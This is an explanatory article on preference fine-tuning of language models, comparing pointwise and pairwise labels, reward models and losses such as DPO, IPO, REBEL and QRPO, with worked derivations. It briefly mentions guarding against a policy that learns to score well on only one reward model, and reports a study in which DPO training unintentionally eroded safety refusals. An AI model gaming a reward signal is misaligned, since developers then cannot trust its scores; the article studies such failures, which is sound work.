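# Pointwise and pairwise supervision in preference fine-tuning, and how to combine verifiable rewards, reward-model scores and ratings in one loss

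## Labels, reward models and losses: where pointwise and pairwise differ

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements of its responses. It follows pre-training and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The judgements can come from people, another language model, or a program that checks answers. A pointwise label is a judgement of one response on its own, such as a mark out of four or a passed test. A pairwise label is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Researchers also describe reward models and training losses as pointwise or pairwise, which causes confusion because a pipeline can be pairwise at one stage and pointwise at the next.

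### One prompt, two responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked several language models "How many r in strawberry?". Most answered two. One spelled the word out, numbered the letters and correctly answered three. We call the short wrong answer A and the spelled-out one B.

An annotator who compares responses A and B produces a single label, "B is better than A", which describes both responses. A program that looks for the number 3 scores each response separately, giving A a 0 and B a 1. A person who rates helpfulness from 0 to 4 might give A a 0 and B a 4. Each of these scores applies to one response and doesn't depend on the other.

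Wang and colleagues collected pointwise and pairwise labels for the same responses. Their annotators first rated each response on five-step scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then compared the responses in pairs, on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. The scale had no zero, to keep annotators from staying neutral. The averaged preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. The two labels still carry different information, because two responses can both earn a 3 for helpfulness while a reader prefers one of them.

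Developers often turn scores into comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. One group built preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings of responses and trained a reward model on the pairs. Another did the same with value estimates that a search procedure had produced for steps of mathematical reasoning. The paper describes pairing in such cases as an "algorithmic choice" rather than a property of the raw feedback. Developers also turn rankings into comparisons. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, broke each ranking into all the comparisons it contained, so that a ranking of four responses yielded six pairs.

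### Reward models: the training data and the input

People cannot judge every response that a training run produces. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score standing in for human judgement. Most reward models learn their scores from comparisons, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

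$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two rewards enters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices. Write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser:

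$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward model}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss requires a pair of responses, but the network computes $r_\phi(x,y_w)$ and $r_\phi(x,y_l)$ in separate passes, so after training it can score any single response. *PaTaRM* (2025), which classifies reward models by their training signal and their input, makes this point about this type of model.

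The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" can mislead here. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes production models for conversational characters, calls the loss above "pointwise" because the resulting model scores one response at a time. Its "pairwise" model reads both responses together and classifies which is better. Both models learn from the same preference data. The developers guide reinforcement learning with the single-response scores and use both models for evaluation, partly to guard against a policy that has only learned to score well on one of them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also uses the terms to describe output, where a pointwise reward model gives each response its own score and a pairwise one returns the better of two. This convention is sensible as long as readers remember that it doesn't specify where the training data came from.

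Reward models that score single responses can also be trained without comparisons. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted rating and the human one. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers can train a yes/no classifier where a response is simply right or wrong, and use its output as the reward. Numerical ratings can also be used to fit differences between responses. Lee and colleagues study a loss that makes the gap between two predicted scores match the gap between the two observed ones. The strongest reward model of Wang and colleagues learned from ratings first and then from comparisons.

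Gao and colleagues support reward models that read two responses together, arguing that telling candidates apart is easier and more consistent than scoring each alone. They cite PairRanker, a comparison model with only 0.4 billion parameters that matched ChatGPT's rankings more closely than its competitors did. Pairwise models are harder to use when a training algorithm needs a number for every response. For eight responses to a prompt, a pointwise model produces eight scores, while a pairwise model needs 28 judgements to compare every pair. Comparing fewer pairs takes less computation, but a response's reward then depends on which other responses it was compared with. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives this as a reason for training its reward model on pairs and then scoring images singly. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, instead keeps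 a two-input preference model as the source of reward during reinforcement learning.

### The loss that trains the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Its loss is separate from the labels and reward models discussed above. Each term of a pointwise loss involves one response, while each term of a pairwise loss involves two responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues classify proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for early ChatGPT, as a pointwise method. They also include KTO, which only requires each response to be labeled desirable or undesirable. The standard pairwise method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

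The distinction between pointwise and pairwise is a little fuzzy. ReMax, a relative of PPO, weights each response by its reward minus the reward of a second response to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues list it as pointwise but concede that it should count as pairwise. It is still pointwise if we count only the responses whose probabilities appear in the loss term.

Two more methods illustrate how freely the stages combine. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), fits the policy to the score of one response at a time. REBEL, an older method, fits it to the difference between two scores. Matrenok et al. compared the two methods on programming problems, scoring each response by the share of tests it passed.

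| Pipeline | Label | Reward model | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human preferences | pairwise | none | pairwise |
| PPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model | pairwise | pointwise | pointwise |
| Driving-scene generator with a two-input preference model | pairwise | pairwise | pointwise (reinforcement learning) |
| QRPO on programming problems | pointwise | none (a program runs the tests) | pointwise |
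| REBEL on programming problems | pointwise | none (a program runs the tests) | pairwise |

In the table, DPO and REBEL differ only in the label, PPO and the driving-scene generator differ only in the reward model, and QRPO and REBEL differ only in the loss. Describing a method as "trained on pairwise preferences" therefore identifies the type of label, but not whether the reward model or the loss is pointwise or pairwise.

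### The objective that the methods share

For all their differences, PPO, DPO, REBEL and QRPO aim at the same target, as Matrenok and colleagues stress. It balances reward against distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

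The first part is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ ($\tau$ in some papers) sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

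If the policy could be any distribution whatever, this problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps. Fix a prompt and write the KL term out, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Next, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever makes the results sum to one:

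$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Finally, put this definition back into the quantity to maximise, which then equals

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which makes the divergence zero.

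Suppose, for example, that only the two strawberry answers exist, that the reference policy produces the wrong one 80% of the time, and that the rewards are 0 for wrong and 1 for right. With $\beta = 0.5$, the right answer's weight is $0.2 \times e^{2} = 1.478$ and the wrong one's is 0.8, so $Z = 2.278$ and the optimal policy answers correctly 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it answers correctly 99.98% of the time.

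Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which anyone with access to both models can compute from their probabilities. The second, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit rewards are 0.588 for the right answer and -0.412 for the wrong one. The second term is 0.412, and adding it to each recovers 1 and 0. For a real language model, the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which is too many to list.

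### How DPO removes the constant

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that comparisons make the constant harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference depends only on a difference of rewards. Substitute the expression above for both of them:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x).$$

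The prompt is the same, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and here it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can report. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser:

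$$s_w = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big], \qquad s_l = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Insert their difference into the reward-model loss from earlier, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

No separate reward model is needed, because the policy's own probabilities serve that role. When a loss term contains only one response, the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not cancel, so the designer has to handle it in some other way.

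To compute one term of the loss, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and B is the winner of the strawberry pair. Suppose also that the reference policy assigns B a log-probability of -45, summed over its tokens (the word fragments that the model generates one by one), and the policy now assigns it -42. For A, the shorter response, the values are -6 and -8. The log-ratios are then 3 for B and -2 for A, and the implicit rewards are 0.3 and -0.2. Their difference is 0.5, so $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$ and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a difference of zero and a loss of 0.693.

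A gradient step on this term raises the log-probability of B and lowers that of A. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$, down from 0.5 at the start, so pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

REBEL relies on the same cancellation but uses scores. If a program has given B a 1 and A a 0, the target difference is 1. The policy's current difference is 0.5, so the loss, which is the squared error, is 0.25. REBEL's loss is lowest when the difference is 1, whereas DPO would keep widening the difference past 1 in ever smaller steps.

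### Offline and online training

DPO was originally an offline method, in which developers collect responses and labels first and the policy learns from that fixed set. Online reinforcement learning pursues the same objective with fresh responses. At each step the current policy generates one or more responses to a prompt, a reward model or a program scores them, and the algorithm subtracts beta times the log-ratio from each score to account for the KL penalty. It then raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lowers that of the others. In PPO, an additional network called the critic learns to predict the baseline. Wang and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, in which the policy answers each prompt four times and the baseline for each response is the average score of the other three. If two of the four strawberry answers are right,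 then before the KL penalty the difference from the baseline is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$ for each right answer and $0 - 2/3 = -0.67$ for each wrong one. These algorithms don't need $Z(x)$, because they improve the policy step by step instead of fitting it to the formula for the optimum.

Offline responses often come from other models, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, warns that the policy then learns from text it would be unlikely to produce itself. Online training avoids that mismatch, but it requires generating text throughout the run and is somewhat unstable when the policy's own responses are poor. The choice between offline and online training is also separate from the choice of loss, as Gao and colleagues argue. For example, developers can run DPO online if they have a judge to compare new responses as they are generated.

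Published comparisons often change several of these things together. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in five ways and tested the results on Arena Hard, a benchmark of demanding prompts on which a judge model marks the answers. Three variants of DPO, trained offline on human comparisons, scored about 53. PPO and REINFORCE, trained online with the same reward model, scored 58.6 and 85.0. Wang and colleagues credit the combination of online training and reward information. That may be right, but PPO and REINFORCE share both of these and a pointwise loss, and the gap between them is still more than four times the gap between PPO and the best DPO run. REINFORCE's answers were also nearly 50% longer than DPO's. These results don't show how much better or worse a pointwise loss performs than a pairwise one, because the PPO and REINFORCE runs also differ from the DPO runs in regime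 and in the source of their reward.

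## What a comparison leaves out, and why that makes mixing harder

A developer turns two scores into a comparison by subtracting one from the other and keeping only the sign, which isn't enough to recover the scores. This loss matters little if the scores were rough guesses. But the size of a score from a test suite or a good reward model is informative, and a developer who combines several sources needs that information to weigh one against another.

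### Gaps and levels

Suppose a reward model scores one pair of responses 0.9 and 0.8, and another pair 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs get the label "the first is better", so DPO treats them identically, although the loser of the close pair is nearly as good as the winner.

Human comparisons keep some of the missing information because annotators disagree more often about close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response gets 52% of the votes when the reward gap is 0.1 and 69% when it is 0.8, so a large collection of votes reflects the size of the gaps. If a developer ranks responses by a fixed score instead, the higher-scoring response wins every time, whatever the gap. The DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite difference between the implicit rewards, and the policy can drift toward giving the losing response zero probability.

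Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) partly to stop this drift, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. IPO is a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

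The IPO loss is zero when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1/2. Because every pair has the same target, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO amplifies the signal from pairs whose true gap is smaller and dampens it for pairs whose true gap is larger. In the example, IPO widens the close pair's gap to five times its true size and leaves the clear pair's gap below its true size.

A comparison also doesn't record how good the two responses are in absolute terms. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 gets the same label as a pair scored 0.2 and 0.1, although only the responses in the first pair are worth imitating. Matrenok and colleagues describe the resulting conflict, in which a pairwise loss still pushes one response down relative to the other when both are better than what the policy currently writes, and still favors one when both are worse.

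Matrenok and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, that had been trained to counteract the usual bias toward long answers. When policies learned directly from its scores, through QRPO or REBEL, a response's length had little relation to its implicit reward. The relation was clear when policies learned from preference labels derived from the same scores, through DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides by length. They conjecture that the correction for length was lost when the scores were converted to binary preferences.

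### Prompts that yield few pairs or none

A prompt with only one response yields no comparison, so pairwise training can't use most thumbs-up and thumbs-down records from a deployed product. A prompt with several responses also yields none if they all have the same score, which happens often with pass/fail checks.

Say that a policy answers a programming problem eight times and $k$ of the answers pass. A usable pair needs one pass and one failure, so there are $k(8-k)$ of them among the 28 possible pairs:

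| Answers that pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable pairs | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that one of two random answers passes and the other fails is $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% for $p = 0.5$, 18% for $p = 0.9$ and 2% for $p = 0.99$. Eight answers all pass 43% of the time at $p = 0.9$ and 92% of the time at $p = 0.99$. Comparisons therefore become scarce as the policy gets better at a type of problem, and they are equally scarce on problems it almost never solves.

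The pair counts also overstate the evidence. The 16 pairs at $k = 4$ come from only eight test results. At $k = 1$, the one passing answer wins all seven pairs. A developer who trains on every available pair gives problems of medium difficulty more than twice the weight of problems with a single success.

Some online algorithms have the same limitation. One version of REINFORCE uses the average score of the other samples as the baseline for each answer. If all eight answers to a prompt pass, each differs from its baseline by $1 - 1 = 0$, and if all eight fail, the difference is also 0. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy learns nothing from either prompt. A baseline from outside the group, such as the critic's prediction in PPO, avoids this. If the critic predicted 0.7, each of the eight passing answers would count as 0.3 better than expected.

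### Why pairs from different sources do not add up

Suppose a developer has unit tests for programming prompts and human ratings for chat prompts. If one program passes 70% of its tests and one chat reply is rated 3 out of 4, it makes no sense to ask which is the better response, because they answer different prompts. The algebra behind DPO also fails here, because the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses share the prompt $x$. For different prompts $x$ and $x'$, the subtraction leaves $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log Z(x')$, which is as hard to compute as the original constant. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts responses to different prompts, but it cannot rely on this cancellation when it does so.

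Each source must supply pairs of responses to its own prompts. The developer can combine these pairs in one dataset, but a pair of programs that differ by one failed test then counts as much as a pair in which one program doesn't run. Weighting the pairs could restore the distinction, but the developer would have to take the weights from the scores or invent them.

The problem remains when two sources judge the same responses. Suppose that response C passes its check (a score of 1) and has a rating of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while response D fails (0) and has a rating of 0.75. The check produces the label "C is better", and the rating produces "D is better". With $d$ for the difference between the implicit rewards, the two DPO terms add up to

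$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. The two labels cancel, and the policy learns to treat C and D alike. Averaging the scores gives 0.75 for C and 0.375 for D, so C leads by 0.375. If D's rating drops to 0.51, C's lead grows to 0.495, while the two labels stay exactly as they were. Averaging requires scores on comparable scales, which takes work of its own, but at least there is something to average.

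### A loss that fixes only a difference

Pairwise losses have another weakness, separate from the problems with labels. In the strawberry example, the log-ratios were 3 for the correct answer B and -2 for the wrong answer A, and the DPO loss was 0.474. If we subtract 10 from both of the policy's log-probabilities, the log-ratios become -7 and -12. Their difference is still 5, so the loss is still 0.474, but the policy is now about 1,100 times less likely than the reference policy to write B.

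Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. Shifting both log-likelihoods by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged. They add that once the difference is large, the loss provides no incentive to raise the two probabilities again if training has lowered both. (Their own method restores a regularizing term that DPO estimates only from labeled responses.)

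IPO has the same weakness. For $\beta = 0.1$, its target margin between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta) = 5$, so its loss in the strawberry example is zero before and after the shift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits how far the ratio between the two responses moves, but not how far each response moves from the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero loss still ranks the pair incorrectly if the reference policy favored the loser by more than the margin. In the strawberry example, the reference policy favored A, the loser, by 39 (a log-probability of -6 against -45), so a margin of 5 leaves A ahead by 34.

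DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't prevent the shift. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The KL divergence is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, t\log t$ over all responses, where $t$ is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. The sum is lowest when every $t$ equals 1, but a single term is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy for that problem gives each response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

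### Evidence that both likelihoods fall

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the log-probability of preferred responses falls while the training loss improves. They produced it with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

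Their explanation is that a model represents each token as a vector, and a training step raises the probability of tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder may point toward a token with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the winner and the loser. The score is

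$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and a higher value means a more similar pair. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each group drawn from a different part of the CHES ranking. The higher a group's scores, the further the winners' likelihood fell. In the groups with low scores it rose, so displacement is not inevitable.

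In the most worrying result, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models that already refused many unsafe requests. They had each model answer every prompt twice and preferred refusals to non-refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the winner. Training reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. Pointwise labels would have recorded both refusals as good, but the comparison marked one as the loser. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the drop disappeared. They also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there.

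Pipano and colleagues tracked individual responses over four passes through a dataset of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that likelihoods also fall on test data.

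Falling likelihoods may not have caused the loss of quality in the summary experiment, since four passes over one dataset could also cause ordinary overfitting. The experiment does show that a pairwise loss can avoid the worst of the decline. Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO loss still compares two responses but replaces the KL penalty with a different penalty. With it, the share of summaries with steadily falling likelihoods dropped to 4.21%, and the win rate stayed near 51%.

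Pointwise losses can also lower both likelihoods. When Matrenok and colleagues ran QRPO on a preference dataset, the average probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell for $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01, while those of preferred responses rose at $\beta = 0.1$. Their best chat results came at $\beta = 0.0003$, where both fell, although at such settings they also saw models improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. A fall in likelihood therefore does not by itself mean that a run is broken. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss gives each response its own target log-ratio, so lowering both log-ratios by 10 changes the loss.

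### Training on the gap between scores

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, take a middle course between labels and single scores by fitting the difference between two scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalize the idea. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two implicit rewards, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,s_1 - s_2\;\big\|\;\eta\, r(x,y_1) - \eta\, r(x,y_2)\big],$$

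where $\eta$ rescales the scores and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the mismatch between the two differences. One choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance. Another turns both differences into Bradley-Terry preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them. Several older losses then become special cases that differ in their target, shown here for $\eta = 1$:

| Loss | Mismatch | Target for 0.9 and 0.8 | Target for 0.9 and 0.1 |
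|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | squared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| REBEL | squared | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reward-aware, KL version | KL | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Score gaps restore the distinction between close and clear pairs. They also make ties usable, since a tied pair has a target of zero, which keeps the two log-ratios equal. They still leave out the level of the scores, because a group of eight passing answers and a group of eight failing ones each produce 28 targets of zero.

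The extra information has not clearly improved results in offline training. Sun and colleagues used one large reward model both to score the training responses and to evaluate the results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, responses after DPO training beat the starting model's 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the KL version of their loss and 63.3% for a squared version. With 70 billion parameters, the figures were 81.7%, 78.7% and 72.1%. Using the same reward model for both should have favored losses that use its scores. However, each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and a random one, so most score gaps were probably wide, and a plain label loses less information when the gap is wide.

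Other comparisons of REBEL and DPO are mixed. Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on each of two chat datasets. REBEL did not clearly beat DPO in any of the four combinations on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a judge model, after correction for length. On programming problems, QRPO did best and REBEL trailed DPO. Gao, Chang and colleagues report that REBEL outperformed DPO on summaries, but only REBEL generated new responses during training.

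The main limitation for mixing is that a score gap still requires two responses to the same prompt. If the scores come from a program or a reward model, a developer can generate and score a second response with modest effort, but if the first response has only an old human rating, the developer would have to find someone to rate the new one by the same standard.

Likelihood underdetermination also survives. As Gao, Chang and colleagues show, if REBEL's error reaches zero on every pair, it follows only that

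$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. If the equation held for every possible response, the probabilities would have to sum to one, which would force $c(x)$ to equal $-\beta\log Z(x)$. A dataset with two responses per prompt leaves it almost entirely free. In the strawberry example, REBEL's error is 0.25 before the policy's log-probabilities drop by 10, and 0.25 afterwards.

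## The per-prompt constant that a pointwise loss must supply

REBEL can leave $c(x)$ undetermined, but a pointwise loss needs a target for each response on its own. The formula for the optimal policy provides one, since it makes the reward equal to the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Squaring the difference between the two sides gives a loss that needs only one response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \left(r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

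The loss is zero when the implicit reward equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$. DPO and REBEL compare two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$. This loss scores each response separately, so the developer has to supply a value for the constant. However, it can learn from a prompt with only one response, or from a prompt with eight responses that all pass.

### What the constant measures

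$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward, tilted toward the best responses. It lies between the reference policy's average reward and its highest reward, closer to the average when $\beta$ is large and closer to the highest when $\beta$ is small. The constant is high for prompts that the reference policy already handles well. The target $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$ is therefore the amount by which a response's reward exceeds this tilted average for the prompt.

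As a worked example, suppose that a program gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference policy passes with probability $p$, then $Z = (1-p) + p\,e^{2}$.

On a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$, $Z$ is $0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639$ and the constant is $0.5 \times \log 1.639 = 0.247$. The target is 0.753 for a pass and -0.247 for a fail. The policy should multiply the reference probability by $\exp(\text{target}/\beta)$, which is 4.51 for a pass and 0.61 for a fail, so passes go from 10% to 45% and fails from 90% to 55%.

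On an easy prompt with $p = 0.9$, $Z$ is $0.1 + 6.650 = 6.750$ and the constant is 0.955. A fail has a target of -0.955, and a pass has a target of only 0.045 because the reference policy already passes most of the time. The optimal pass rate is 98.5%.

If the developer sets the constant to zero, a pass has a target of 1 on both prompts and a fail has a target of 0. A target of 1 multiplies the probability by $e^2 = 7.39$, and a target of 0 leaves it unchanged. On the hard prompt, passes would go to 74% while fails stayed at 90%. On the easy prompt, passes would have to reach 665%, which is impossible. The target probabilities add up to 164% on the hard prompt and 675% on the easy one, which are the two values of $Z$.

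Training then settles on a compromise. If the training responses come from the reference policy, the average loss for a policy with pass rate $q$ is

$$p\left(1 - 0.5\log\frac{q}{p}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(0.5\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

The loss reaches its minimum at a pass rate of 29.5% on the hard prompt and 95.6% on the easy one. The pass rate on the hard prompt is a third lower than intended, and the policy fails the easy prompt about three times as often as it should.

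A single constant for both prompts doesn't solve the problem either. With the average of the two, 0.601, the fit lands at 71.5% and 97.5%:

| | Reference passes 10% | Reference passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.247 | 0.955 |
| Target for a pass | 0.753 | 0.045 |
| Target for a fail | -0.247 | -0.955 |
| Optimal pass rate | 45.1% | 98.5% |
| Pass rate with the constant at 0 | 29.5% | 95.6% |
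| Pass rate with the constant at 0.601 | 71.5% | 97.5% |

A pass rate of 71.5% takes the policy further from the reference than the developer's choice of beta allows. With the shared constant, the two targets on the hard prompt add up to only 49%. Passes and fails are the only outcomes in the toy example, so the fit has to distribute the rest between them. A real policy could meet both targets and give the other 51% to unscored responses outside the dataset, a risk the toy example doesn't show.

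A smaller $\beta$ brings the constants closer together but makes the errors more serious. At $\beta = 0.1$, the constants are 0.770 and 0.989, and the distance between them, measured in log-ratios, grows from 1.4 to 2.2.

### Pointwise DPO

Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, derived an early pointwise version of DPO for yes/no labels. Their examples of data that pairwise methods handle badly were forum answers with vote counts and a red-teaming dataset with a single dialogue for each prompt. They assumed that a response earns a yes ($z=1$) with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$ and a no ($z=0$) otherwise, and then replaced the reward with its expression in terms of the policy. With $s$ for the implicit reward, the loss for one response is

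$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pointwise DPO}} = -z\log\sigma\big(s + \beta\log Z(x)\big) - (1-z)\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(s+\beta\log Z(x)\big)\Big).$$

For numerical scores, they proposed a squared error instead, which is the regression loss above.

Both formulas still include the constant, but the gradient that Cai and colleagues analyze omits it. In that gradient, a response's log-probability moves in proportion to $\beta(z - \sigma(s))$. Omitting the constant is equivalent to setting it to zero, which UNA, a later method for combining several kinds of feedback, does explicitly by setting $Z(x)$ to 1. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so without the constant, the predicted chance of a yes starts at 50% for every response, even on prompts where users approve of nearly everything.

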